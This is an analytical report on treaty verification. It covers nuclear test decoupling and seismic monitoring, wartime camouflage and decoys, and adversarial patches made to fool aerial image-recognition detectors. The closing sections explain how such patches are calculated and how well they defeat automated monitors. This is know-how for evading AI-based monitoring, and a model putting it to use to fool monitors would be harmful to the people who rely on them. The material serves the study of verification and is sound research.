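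But Sterling was a very small bomb, and the only other well-documented test in a salt cavity made cheating look harder. In 1971 the Soviet Union created a cavity about 74 metres across with a 64-kiloton explosion at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. In 1976 it set off a bomb of 8 to 10 kilotons inside. The cavity was big enough to fully muffle only about 3 kilotons, and distant stations measured a signal reduced by a factor of just 12 to 15. Instruments as far away as Canada recorded the explosion, and news reports at the time said that analysts had promptly recognised it as a decoupled test.

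Simulations do not settle what would happen at larger yields. *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt*, a study from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, reported that simulations agreed well with both the American and the Soviet pairs of explosions. The National Research Council disagreed, finding that models adjusted to fit Sterling predicted a reduction by a factor of 50 to 65 at Azgir, several times what the distant stations measured.

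A third test, Mill Yard, took place in soft rock in Nevada in 1985. The Office of Technology Assessment credited it with a 70-fold reduction, but the National Research Council considers the amount uncertain. The comparison explosion was about a hundred times larger and in a different place, so Mill Yard adds little evidence for a factor of 70.

### What the monitor would record

A fully decoupled 1-kiloton test produces low-frequency waves like those of a tamped explosion of about 14 tons (1,000 ÷ 70). Seismic magnitude is logarithmic, and each unit represents a tenfold change in wave amplitude. A 70-fold reduction in amplitude therefore lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85 units.

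For geologically stable regions, one formula the National Research Council uses is magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀ W, where W is the yield in kilotons. A tamped one-kiloton test would register at magnitude 4.45 and a decoupled one at about 2.6. The table extends the calculation to larger tests, on the generous assumption that the full 70-fold reduction still applies.

| Yield | Cavity radius | Cavity volume | Tamped explosion it resembles | Magnitude |
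|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 25 m | 65,000 m³ | 14 tons | 2.6 |
| 5 kilotons | 43 m | 330,000 m³ | 71 tons | 3.3 |
| 10 kilotons | 54 m | 650,000 m³ | 143 tons | 3.6 |

Whether these signals would reveal the test depends on where the stations are. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a network outside the Soviet Union could detect events there down to at least magnitude 3.5. With stations inside the country, the limit fell to between 2.0 and 2.5. The internal network would therefore detect a muffled one-kiloton test, but as one of a great many small events. Even that network could distinguish bombs from earthquakes and mine blasts in 90 per cent of cases only at about magnitude 3.5 or above.

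The 14-ton equivalence also does not hold at high frequencies. The waves from a decoupled explosion stay strong up to higher frequencies than those from a tamped explosion of the same yield, so the gap narrows. Based on Salmon and Sterling, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that decoupling would reduce the signal from a kiloton by a factor of only about 7 at 20 cycles per second, making it resemble a tamped explosion of more than 100 tons. The National Research Council's figures are more favourable to the cheat, with a factor of 30 at about 15 cycles and 10 at about 25. The Salmon instruments recorded poorly above 20 cycles, so the exact reduction there is uncertain, but on either estimate a nearby station has a much better chance of detecting the test than a distant one.

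### What else the cheater must do

Muffling the seismic waves does not hide the excavation. The cheapest way to make a large cavity in salt is to dissolve it, which takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water for each cubic metre of salt removed. A cavity for a 1-kiloton test would need about 460,000 cubic metres of water, enough to fill 180 Olympic swimming pools, and the state would have to dispose of the brine. For 5 kilotons, the Office of Technology Assessment expected many months or perhaps a year of continuous pumping. It also pointed out that a working salt mine could provide a cover story, so the state might disguise the work instead of hiding it.

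A cavity full of brine does not muffle an explosion, and draining it removes some of the support for its walls. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used 15 nuclear explosions near Astrakhan to make storage cavities in salt. Most, and perhaps all, of them closed within several years. Many countries also lack suitable salt. North Korea has no known salt deposits, so it would have to mine hard rock and hide the rubble from satellites. Nobody is known to have built a large enough cavity in hard rock at a safe depth. Norway's underground skating arena for the 1994 Winter Olympics spans 61 metres but lies at most 50 metres down, too shallow to contain a sizeable test.

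Reusing a cavity from an old test would avoid the digging. But verifiers know where the larger cavities are, and a new tremor at any of them would look suspicious. Making a new cavity with a bomb would be even harder to hide, because that explosion would have to be about 14 times as large as the one the cavity was meant to conceal.

The state must also contain the radioactive gas. A decoupled test makes weaker seismic waves than a tamped one of the same yield, but just as much radioactivity. The National Academy of Sciences calculated in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) that the gas from a 1-kiloton decoupled test in salt would press on about 8,000 square metres of cavity wall at around 150 atmospheres. In hard rock, any crack in the wall could let out xenon, which monitoring stations can detect in tiny amounts. Experience with tamped tests is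 of limited help because the methods that seal them do not work for decoupled ones.

The state also has to predict the yield before it digs the cavity. This may be difficult, since a new design may need testing because its designers are unsure how it will perform. Latter thought an error would matter little, because the Cowboy chemical explosions suggested that an overloaded cavity loses its muffling only gradually. One Cowboy charge exceeded the pressure limit about 15 times over, and its seismic signal was still reduced by a factor of 30. The nuclear test at Azgir exceeded its cavity's capacity only about threefold but was muffled much less. A cheat who relied on the chemical experiments would therefore have overestimated the margin for error.

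Everyone involved would also have to keep quiet. A weapons programme would often need a series of tests, and each would add another chance of a leak or a recording. Repeated small events in one place are also suspicious in themselves.

### Hiding behind earthquakes and mine blasts

Another plan is to hide a test in an earthquake. The state would prepare the device, wait months or years for a large earthquake nearby, then judge the earthquake's size and fire within minutes. Explosions produce more high-frequency waves than earthquakes do, so analysts can filter out much of a distant earthquake's signal and find the explosion. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment no longer considered the plan credible, although it thought stations inside the Soviet Union might be necessary to rule it out at a few kilotons. Both later studies rejected the plan.

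A related proposal was to fire several explosions in sequence to imitate an earthquake. This might have fooled analysts who compared waves at only two periods, about 1 and 20 seconds, but digital recordings cover a much broader range of periods.

Mine blasts are a better cover because the state controls their timing. The United States uses about two million tons of chemical explosive in mining each year. But mines usually fire a large blast as a long series of small charges, which breaks rock efficiently and makes weak seismic waves, so a nuclear explosion stands out because it releases its energy all at once. The two later studies accept a rule that a tamped explosion can be hidden only if it is no more than about 10 per cent of the size of the mine blast.

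The National Research Council applied that rule to the strongest routine mine signals, which reach a magnitude of about 3.9. A nuclear explosion of 200 to 600 tons would produce the same magnitude, so only a test of about 20 to 60 tons could be hidden behind such a signal. Hiding a one-kiloton test would require both decoupling and masking it. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this combination, at yields of 1 to 5 kilotons, the hardest case for a monitoring network inside the country.

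Routine blasting also gives the verifier a baseline. The National Research Council identified six mining regions among nearly 42,000 seismic events from 2007 and 2008 because the events there clustered in daylight hours. Analysts can compare each new blast in these regions with hundreds of earlier ones. The weak point is following up on an odd signal. If a state explains it as a single large chemical explosion, the 1996 test-ban treaty gives other governments no easy way to check, because reporting such explosions is voluntary.

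### Software and weak signals

More sensitive analysis has since made very small events easier to find. After the Soviet Union broke up, records from stations in Central Asia became available, and seismologists found 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site, most of them below a kiloton, that they had missed in more distant recordings. A cheat therefore has to plan for stations outside the treaty network and for analysts who may examine the recordings years later.

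Waveform correlation searches a recording for a faint copy of an earlier signal from almost the same place. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences said it was little used but might become the preferred way to find very small events. Seismologists now also train neural networks on labelled recordings to pick out weak waves from noise. These networks can work where there is no earlier event to match.

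Machine-learning software can detect a tremor more easily than it can identify a muffled, or "decoupled", nuclear explosion. Earthquakes and mine blasts provide plenty of training examples, but the National Research Council counts only three decoupled nuclear explosions, two of them partly decoupled or uncertain. Developers can simulate more, but if they use the models that misjudged the Azgir test, the software will learn those models' errors.

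### From a scenario to an estimate

The test-ban studies suggest a general method in four steps:

1. List the ways a state could cheat, including combinations. For AI agreements, the list might include data centres under water.
2. Work out what each plan requires in money, time, people and equipment, and which signatures the work would leave.
3. Estimate the chance of passing each hurdle, given that the state has passed the earlier ones, and multiply the chances.
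4. Repeat the calculation for larger violations until the chance of escape becomes too low for the state to risk it.

The National Academy of Sciences listed ten questions that a decoupler would have to answer, from finding the right geology to keeping everyone silent, but it did not assign them probabilities or multiply them. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation would work.

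| Hurdle | Chance at 1 kiloton | Chance at 5 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Dig the cavity unnoticed | 80% | 50% |
| Keep the cavity from collapsing | 90% | 80% |
| Contain the gas | 80% | 60% |
| Keep the yield within the cavity's capacity | 90% | 80% |
| Escape seismic identification | 80% | 40% |
| **Pass all five** | **41%** | **8%** |

Each step in hiding a 1-kiloton test looks achievable, but the plan as a whole fails more often than it succeeds. The odds get worse with repeated testing. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of containing its gas, the chance that five tests all contain it is only 33 per cent.

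The product is only as accurate as the estimates multiplied to get it. Hurdles are rarely independent, because a state with excellent engineers is likely to pass several. Multiplying average chances as if they were unrelated would make cheating look harder than it is. The last step also depends on how much risk a government will accept. A government willing to accept a one-in-three chance of success might try the 1-kiloton test, while one that wanted even odds would try neither. The list also covers only plans that somebody has thought of and taken seriously, so it would have left out Iraq's calutrons.

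Even without probabilities, considering the whole plan greatly lowers the estimate of how large a test a state could hide. A network that can detect a tamped explosion of 100 tons would seem to miss a decoupled one of up to 7 kilotons, because decoupling can reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 70. The National Academy of Sciences made that calculation but rejected the result as implausible, since the cheat would also have to overcome all the other obstacles. It concluded that a state could not reliably hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons.

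Other estimates of the largest test that could be hidden have also fallen since 1960, when Latter wrote that a 100-kiloton explosion could escape detection by the planned network. By 1988 most experts thought evasion was not credible above 10 kilotons, and most thought that good internal stations and strict treaty rules could lower the limit to about 5. In 2012 the National Research Council's seismologists argued that evasion was not credible even at 1 to 10 kilotons for the countries that most concerned the United States. Better instruments explain part of the fall. Much of the rest comes from replacing a theoretical 300-fold reduction in the seismic signal with a measured 70-fold one, and from accounting for the practical obstacles.

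### Can a clever scenario sink a treaty?

Critics of the method object that anyone can invent a way to cheat, and that an ingenious plan can block an agreement whether or not a state could carry it out. The 1959 talks in Geneva seem to support this objection. Latter, a member of the American side who publicly opposed a test ban, presented the cavity theory there. The Soviet scientists first refused to discuss it, then argued that a cavity would have no effect or might even strengthen the signal. Their leader, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked whether Latter had come to help end testing "or to prevent that". The talks failed, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

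Decoupling was only one of the disputes. According to Barth, the Americans and Soviets also disagreed about the quality of seismographs, the choice of data and the number of earthquakes each year that were as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans put that number at 25,000 and the Soviets, in their final report, at 3,000. A ban on underground tests might well have failed even without the cavity theory.

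Latter's politics also had no bearing on whether he was right. Hans Bethe, a physicist and open supporter of arms control, defended the theory alongside him, and the Sterling test later confirmed the principle, though the muffling was much weaker than they had predicted. Ignoring the scenario would have left a gap in the treaty, and working through it showed where more seismic stations would help and which rules to add, such as advance notice and inspection of large chemical explosions in areas with thick salt.

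The critics have a stronger argument about the burden of proof. Opponents of a treaty could cite the possibility of cheating without showing that a state could manage it. Latter's group produced the theory in about a year, but the first nuclear test of it came seven years later. The National Research Council found it surprising that decoupling had served for 50 years as a main argument against verification with so little data behind it.

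Asking how much a cheating plan would cost and how likely it is to work would make such arguments harder to sustain, but deciding whether a ban is worthwhile would still require political judgement. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that every network has a yield below which it cannot monitor tests with confidence. It argued that a ban could still be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed the harm from any tests small enough to escape detection.

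## What camouflage and decoys have achieved in war

Seismologists could measure the effect of muffling by comparing two explosions in the same salt. Armies and navies have used camouflage and decoys much more often, but rarely with such a good comparison. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, write that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine examine deception. They also quote a 2003 RAND study that found research on deception by animals more rigorous than research on deception by armies.

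### Dazzle painting

In 1917, as German submarines sank growing numbers of merchant ships, Britain began painting its ships with bold stripes and angular shapes. Norman Wilkinson, a marine artist and naval officer, ran the scheme, which became known as dazzle. Wilkinson explained in *Lieutenant Norman Wilkinson, to Rear Admiral Clement Greatorex, Director of Naval Equipment* (1917) that a submarine would probably find a ship by its smoke and that no colour could conceal a hull against the sky, but that violent contrasts might still mislead the attacker about the ship's size and course. Patterns differed from ship to ship and between the two sides of each ship, so that the enemy would not get used to any one design.

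Torpedoes were slow, so a submarine had to aim well ahead of its target, and a commander who misjudged the target's course could miss. A German torpedo travelling at 35 knots took about 40 seconds to cover 750 metres, and in that time a ship at 20 knots moved more than 400 metres.

Overall shipping losses don't show whether dazzle camouflage worked. Submarines hit 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918. *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024) attributes the 1917 rise to a threefold increase in submarine activity and notes that historians usually credit convoys with the 1918 fall.

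In April 1918 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, planned a small committee to judge whether the results of dazzle painting justified the time and labour, according to Warshipsresearch's *British Committee of Dazzle-Painting appointed in April 1918* (2026). The Admiralty's figures from that year compare dazzle-painted ships with plain ones.

| | Dazzle-painted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which a submarine attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
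| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |
| Ships over 5,000 tons | 38% | 13% |

Wilkinson would have hoped for the results in the second and third rows, since a commander who misjudges a ship's course should hit its middle less often. But the painted ships were much larger, and a large ship may survive a hit that would sink a small one. *The Dazzling Zoologist* (Murphy and Bellamy, 2009) reports that the 1918 enquiry concluded dazzle had little effect on the rate of attack, though it raised the morale of merchant seamen. American officials were more enthusiastic. They often pointed out that only about 1 per cent of their painted ships had been sunk, but they never compared that figure with the losses of unpainted ships.

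Accounts from the submarines don't settle whether dazzle paint worked either. One U-boat captain recalled that he had to come within half a mile of a painted ship before he could tell that it was one ship and which way it was going. But a historian cited in the notes to Wilkinson's letter concluded that dazzle never fooled a German submarine, because a ship's wake showed its course.

### A century of rechecking

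The first experiment seemed to show that paint had a huge effect. In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had observers look at painted model ships through a periscope and set a dial to the direction each ship seemed to be heading. Some observers were wrong by as much as 60 degrees.

Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, reanalysed Blodgett's data and found that most of the error in judging a ship's course did not come from the paint. People tend to see a distant ship as sailing parallel to the horizon, even when it is heading partly towards or away from them. This bias was roughly 19 to 23 degrees, while the paint turned the apparent course by only about 7 degrees. As a check, Meese and Strong showed 16 people Blodgett's photographs both with the original patterns and with the ships edited to plain grey. The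 average error was about 19 degrees for both versions.

Lovell and colleagues had already found the same two effects using a computer model of the liner *Mauretania*. A regular grid of circles, drawn so that the ship's side seemed to recede, turned its apparent course by about 10 degrees. The pattern Wilkinson had designed for the real *Mauretania* turned it only about one degree more than grey paint did. The patterns also weakened the horizon bias, probably because their edges helped people make out the ship's shape. This was a disadvantage for the ship because the bias itself caused aiming errors.

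Lovell and colleagues fed the measured errors into simulated torpedo attacks. Dazzle gave little or no overall protection compared with grey. The two errors added up on some courses and cancelled out on others. When the simulation assumed an experienced submariner, who would be less prone to the horizon bias, a strong pattern helped large, fast ships except at close range. The volunteers were mostly sailing enthusiasts and students judging still pictures, so nobody knows how closely their errors match those of a wartime commander.

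A pattern painted on a ship can also make its type or speed harder to judge. Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues showed in *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception* (2011) that bold patterns distort judgements of speed, but mainly for objects that cross the field of view quickly. A ship a kilometre away crosses the field of view at less than one degree a second, which is far too slow for the effect to matter.

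### The dummy army of 1944

Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies made it look as though an army in south-east England was preparing to cross to the Pas-de-Calais, the shortest route to France. They used inflatable tanks and trucks, described in an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, along with fake radio traffic and double agents. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, consider the deception a triumph for British planners, who convinced the Germans to expect the invasion at Calais. German commanders held back forces there even after the landings had begun.

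The deception as a whole clearly worked, but it is hard to say how much the inflatables contributed. The Germans heard the story from several sources and already considered Calais the most likely landing site. NATO's deception doctrine, which Ryan and Singer summarise, advises planners to reinforce what an opponent already believes because changing a belief is harder. India benefited in the same way in 1998, when American analysts already doubted that it would conduct a nuclear test.

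### Kosovo: the claims and the wrecks

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to drive Serb forces out of Kosovo. Afterwards the Pentagon announced its count of the equipment the aircraft had destroyed. Investigators from the US and other NATO air forces then spent weeks searching Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. *Newsweek* obtained their findings in 2000, and Democracy Now!'s *Serbian historian responds to Pentagon report* reported both counts.

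| Equipment | Pentagon's claim | Verified on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 20 |

The investigators found evidence for 58 strikes, against 744 that NATO had called "confirmed", according to The Independent.

NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had published a different assessment in September 1999. It counted 93 tanks and self-propelled guns as struck, meaning damaged or destroyed. But Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, shows that NATO had physical evidence of only 26 destroyed vehicles, 14 of them tanks. The two sides therefore agreed about the tank wrecks but disagreed about the other 67 strikes in Clark's total, which NATO had accepted based on other sources.

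Defenders of the higher figure argued that *Newsweek* had misunderstood its source document, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* described as a working draft from one part of the assessment team. *True Blue*, in the same magazine, pointed out that the team's job was to examine Serb equipment still in Kosovo, so it would have missed anything the Serbs had towed away. A critic replied in a letter to the magazine that the team had visited virtually every site where a pilot claimed a kill and found few wrecks. He added that air forces had blamed missing wrecks on enemy recovery crews since Normandy.

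Decoys explain some of the gap, but neither count shows how much. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) remembered seeing more and more decoys as the campaign went on. The investigators also thought pilots had mistaken other military vehicles, and even civilian ones, for tanks and armoured carriers. Kosovo is good evidence that people looking from the air can badly overestimate what they have hit, but it gives little support for any particular success rate for dummy tanks.

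### Tyres, stripes and dummies in Ukraine

Around August 2023, old tyres began to appear on the wings of Russian bombers. Journalists at TWZ, a defence news site, suspected that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare a camera view with stored pictures of the target. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave this explanation some support a year later, saying that many computer vision models struggle to identify a plane with tyres on its wings (quoted in Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). Moore's statement suggests the tyres could work, but it doesn't show that a missile ever missed a bomber because of them.

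In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian army trucks with white stripes or swirls painted over their dark bodywork and wheels. Ukraine was attacking supply routes far behind the front with drones, some of which use AI to recognise targets. Experts said the paint "may be designed" to disrupt that software, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026).

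In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation at the University of Texas, said that painting stripes on a truck might confuse a drone's software because the truck would look unlike any in the software's training images. But he expected each paint job to work only briefly, until developers retrained the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles.

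Others doubted that the stripes would work even at first. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) reports that a pro-war Russian channel thought they were unlikely to affect the drones' current software. That July, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) noted that people still fly the drones by remote control. A striped truck is easier for a person to spot than a green one. Newdick adds that developers could train a drone to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them. Russia could respond by constantly changing the pattern, as Wilkinson did, and retraining the drones for each new one would take programmers a lot of time.

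The closest thing to a measurement is a 2016 experiment by Bekers, De Meyer and Strobbe, which Lovell and colleagues cite. They put dazzle patterns on computer models of two ships and tested a recognition program on them. In bright weather the patterns reduced the program's accuracy from 72 to 56 per cent, although nobody had designed them to defeat that particular program. In poor weather they made little difference. The program still identified most of the ships, even though it had been trained only on unpainted ones.

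Both armies have also used inflatable and wooden copies of weapons. Even when the enemy destroys one, it is hard to judge whether the decoy worked, because the attacker may have known it might be a dummy or may have had nothing else worth hitting. The side that made the decoy rarely knows whether either was true, and has reasons either to exaggerate its success or to keep quiet.

Ukrainian forces used sound as a decoy before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. Their drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines and played recorded Ukrainian voices through them. Ryan and Singer report that the Ukrainians took the trench, but they also sent in dozens of armed ground robots, so the result can't be credited to the loudspeakers alone.

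### More sensors, more to imitate

Wilkinson had to mislead only a human eye at a periscope. Modern cameras can also record near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red. Living leaves reflect it strongly but many green paints don't, so a vehicle that blends into a wood in an ordinary photograph may stand out in an infrared one. Spectral sensors measure brightness in many narrow bands of colour and can distinguish netting or painted metal from real plants of the same shade.

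Thermal cameras record the heat objects give off. Stripes do little to hide a warm engine, and Newdick suggests that they may not affect infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said that much depends on how the drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature. Radar sends out radio waves and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Metal returns a much stronger echo than bare wood or fabric.

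These sensors made camouflage harder to engineer, because paint alone is no longer enough. A cover now has to disguise colour, heat and radar echoes together, and solving one problem can make another worse. For example, insulation can mask a hot engine, but the heat still has to escape somewhere.

Convincing decoys have become harder to make for the same reason. A plain inflatable tank can look right in a photograph, but it is cold and returns a weak radar echo. Even if its makers correct both faults, it leaves no tracks and sends no radio signals. If a decoy has a 70 per cent chance of passing any one sensor, and the sensors are independent, it has a 34 per cent chance of passing three and a 17 per cent chance of passing five.

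That calculation assumes that the monitor rejects anything that fails even one check. This rule makes the monitor hard to fool with decoys but easier to hide from, because a state only has to suppress one of the expected signatures. If the monitor instead flags a site whenever any one sensor responds, the state has to suppress every signature, but even a crude decoy will raise an alarm.

Geist and Blumenthal also doubt that adding sensors will automatically favour the watcher, because software that combines many noisy sources relies on approximations that are sometimes wrong, while the hiding side knows the truth about its own forces. This was a forecast, and little public evidence exists to test it. In 2022 the U.S. Naval Institute article found published research on fooling image and sound models but none on fooling radar classifiers.

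### What does not carry over to treaties

Each of these wartime deceptions needed to work only for a limited time. A ship's paint had to mislead a submarine commander about its course only for the few minutes before he fired. A striped truck needs to get past a drone only once on each trip. Even the 1944 deception had to last only until the Allies were securely ashore. A forbidden site, by contrast, has to stay hidden indefinitely. Syria had to keep its reactor secret for about six years but failed to do so.

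A treaty verifier also has more time to resolve a doubtful image than a drone, which has to determine at once whether a shape is a truck. The verifier can wait for another picture, taken in different weather or with a different sensor, and can rerun an improved model on old images. A pattern that Humphreys expects to fail after retraining would then fail in every past photograph as well.

A treaty may also allow inspectors to visit a site while it is still in use. In Kosovo, people on the ground cast doubt within weeks on much of what pilots had reported over 78 days, even though the Serb forces had already left. Human analysts also make conspicuous disguises riskier. The tyres on the bombers' wings may have confused software, but they were easy to see in commercial satellite images and drew attention to the aircraft.

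Some of the differences between war and treaty monitoring help a state that cheats. A dazzle pattern had to work from many angles and in any light, while a state hiding a fixed building can design the disguise for the view from above. The inspected state can also refuse a visit. A pilot who suspects that a tank is real can bomb it, whereas a verifier who suspects a building has to convince other governments.

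Mistrust also does more harm under a treaty than in war. Enemies expect to be deceived, but a treaty depends on honest states being able to show that they are complying. Geist and Blumenthal warn that better deception would make even sincere openness less convincing, because neither side could rule out that the other had staged what it was showing.

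## Patterns calculated to fool image recognition

Someone with a copy of an image-recognition model can calculate which changes to a picture will make the model misread it, whereas Norman Wilkinson drew his dazzle patterns by eye. Researchers have made many of these adversarial examples by editing image files, but have tested printed patterns from the air much less often. *CBA* (2023), a paper on hiding objects from aerial detectors, called such physical attacks "somewhat scarce", and the published results conflict.

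### Why a small change can flip the answer

An image model turns pixel values into a score, such as its confidence that a picture contains a car. Slightly changing one pixel barely moves the score, but a picture has many pixels. An attacker who has the model can work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the score, then shift every pixel in that direction so that the small effects add up.

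Suppose an image has 256 × 256 pixels, or 65,536, and changing any one of them by an amount too small to notice moves the network's score for "car" by 0.00001. If every change lowers the score, it falls by about 0.66, for example from 0.9 to 0.24. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.003, because most of the effects cancel out. In real networks the effects do not add up this exactly, but for small changes they come close enough for the method to work.

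Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, write the attacker's problem in a general form:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ

Here x is the original image, y is the correct answer, f is the model and δ is the change. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is, so the attacker looks for the change that makes the model most wrong. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. For someone who can edit the image file, Δ might allow a tiny change to every pixel. A state that paints its own roof can change the colours by any amount, but only within the roof. A printable pattern calculated in this way is called an adversarial patch.

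Light, angle and distance vary from one photograph to the next, so a patch has to work on average over many images. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much this requirement lowers a patch's success rate. They simulated 2-metre patches on vehicle roofs and tested them on a model that outlines vehicles in aerial images. When they calculated a separate patch for each of 24 images, the model missed the vehicle in all 24. A single patch meant for every vehicle succeeded in 58 per cent of the same images, and in 42 per cent when they limited it to printable designs.

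A state hiding one building would face a problem somewhere between those two. The state needs a pattern for only one roof, but the pattern has to work every time a satellite passes, in every season and from several angles.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

An attacker with full knowledge has the verifier's model and can calculate a pattern directly against it, while one with no knowledge has to use a substitute model and hope that the pattern also fools the real one. An attacker with partial knowledge might know, for example, which public model the verifier adapted. An inspected state would probably have partial knowledge at best, unless the treaty obliged the verifier to share its monitor.

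An inspected state can attempt a physical attack more easily than a digital one, but the pattern must still work after it has been printed, weathered and blurred by the camera.

### How much of a pattern a satellite records

Most of the patches that researchers have printed would be too small to work on a satellite. Shrestha and colleagues express the limit as

texels per image pixel = R × g / s

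R is the number of texels (cells of the pattern) across the patch, s is the width of the patch in metres, and g is the ground sample distance in metres per pixel. The camera averages everything inside a pixel into a single colour, so the more texels each pixel contains, the more of the calculated detail is lost. The table applies the formula to patterns 256 texels wide.

| Width of pattern | Ground sample distance | Image pixels across the pattern | Texels per image pixel |
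|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 5.6 cm (low-flying drone) | 36 | 7 |
| 2 m | 30 cm (sharp satellite image) | 7 | 38 |
| 50 m | 30 cm | 167 | 1.5 |
| 50 m | 10 m (coarse satellite image) | 5 | 51 |

In a 30-centimetre satellite image, the 2-metre patch shrinks to about 45 pixels in total, each averaging nearly 1,500 texels. The simulations suggest that this is far too few for the patch to work. Shrestha and colleagues' printable patch, seen from almost directly above, fooled the outlining model in 69 per cent of images taken from 19 to 30 metres, where it was roughly 50 to 75 pixels wide. From 50 to 63 metres, it was about 25 pixels wide and succeeded in less than 4 per cent. The drop is steep, although each percentage comes from only 55 to 68 images of three vehicles.

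Buildings are large enough to avoid this problem. A 50-metre roof spans about 167 pixels in the same satellite image, far more than the patch spanned in the most successful simulations. Limited resolution therefore gives much more protection to a monitor that looks for trucks than to one that looks for halls or data centres.

A person would immediately notice a pattern that large, but its purpose is to keep the image out of the analysts' queue. A verifier can reduce the risk by having people check a random sample of unflagged images. Change detection also helps, because a newly painted roof no longer matches the baseline.

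### Printed patterns seen from the air

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, reported the clearest success. They attacked a car detector based on YOLOv3, a widely used program, and had full knowledge of the model. They printed one pattern on a sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, laid on a car's roof, and another on three long strips, laid on the ground around the car. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres.

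They measured each patch's effect with the objectness score ratio, which is the detector's average confidence that an object is present with the patch, divided by its average confidence without it. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and a ratio near 0 means it removed almost all of the detector's confidence. On the street, the roof sheets produced ratios of 0.20 to 0.34, while the strips produced 0.43 for one car and 0.75 for another. In the car park, the roof sheet produced 0.21 on one car but 0.51 and 0.75 on the other two.

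Whether a given ratio is low enough to hide the car depends on the detection threshold. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. A ratio of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.18, well below the threshold, so the monitor misses the car. A ratio of 0.75 lowers it only to 0.675, and the monitor still flags the car.

Woo and Lee (2026) appear to confirm the result in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. In their digital tests, the strips lowered the objectness score of each detected car by an average of 86 per cent and the roof patch by 73 per cent, against 21 and 29 per cent for random patterns. In street tests of the printed roof patch, they report objectness score ratios of 0.20 to 0.34.

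But the ratios in their physical results are identical to those of Du and colleagues, the total numbers of video frames match, and the table's caption cites the earlier paper. The two papers therefore contain only one set of field measurements. This has already confused Shrestha and colleagues, who cite the first paper as evidence that patches work outdoors and the second as independent evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results.

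The field data support both readings, depending on the patch. A ratio of 0.25 roughly equals a 75 per cent reduction, so the printed roof sheet worked about as well on the street as its digital version. The strips did much worse, with reductions of 57 and 25 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground depend on exact placement, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car.

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They put 4-foot printed patches on the Jeep and other patches on the ground along its route. In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

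The same kind of patch had worked when added digitally to image files. Against a model trained on aerial photographs of cars, the smaller patch cut a standard accuracy score from 0.45 to 0.19, while a random patch of the same size cut it to 0.40. The printed patches also caused false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing had not stopped them from working.

Scale probably caused the failure. One of the team's patterns covered a square 48 metres across in the satellite images used to calculate it, but the printed version was 1.2 metres across, about one-fortieth as wide. The team later found that digitally shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size was enough to cancel its effect. It had designed only one pattern to withstand changes in size, and only up to a factor of two.

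Du and colleagues prepared much more carefully, calculating their patterns from hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park, at roughly the size the patch would appear. They also allowed for changes in light and for the colours a printer can produce. Hartnett and colleagues' test is good evidence that a poorly prepared attack fails, but weaker evidence about what a state could do with time and engineers. The team suspected, however, that even far greater resources would not make patches reliable.

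Du and colleagues did not film cars carrying random patterns for comparison. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered scores by 29 per cent on the street and 51 per cent in the car park, so part of the effect outdoors may have come from covering the roof with paper, whatever was printed on it.

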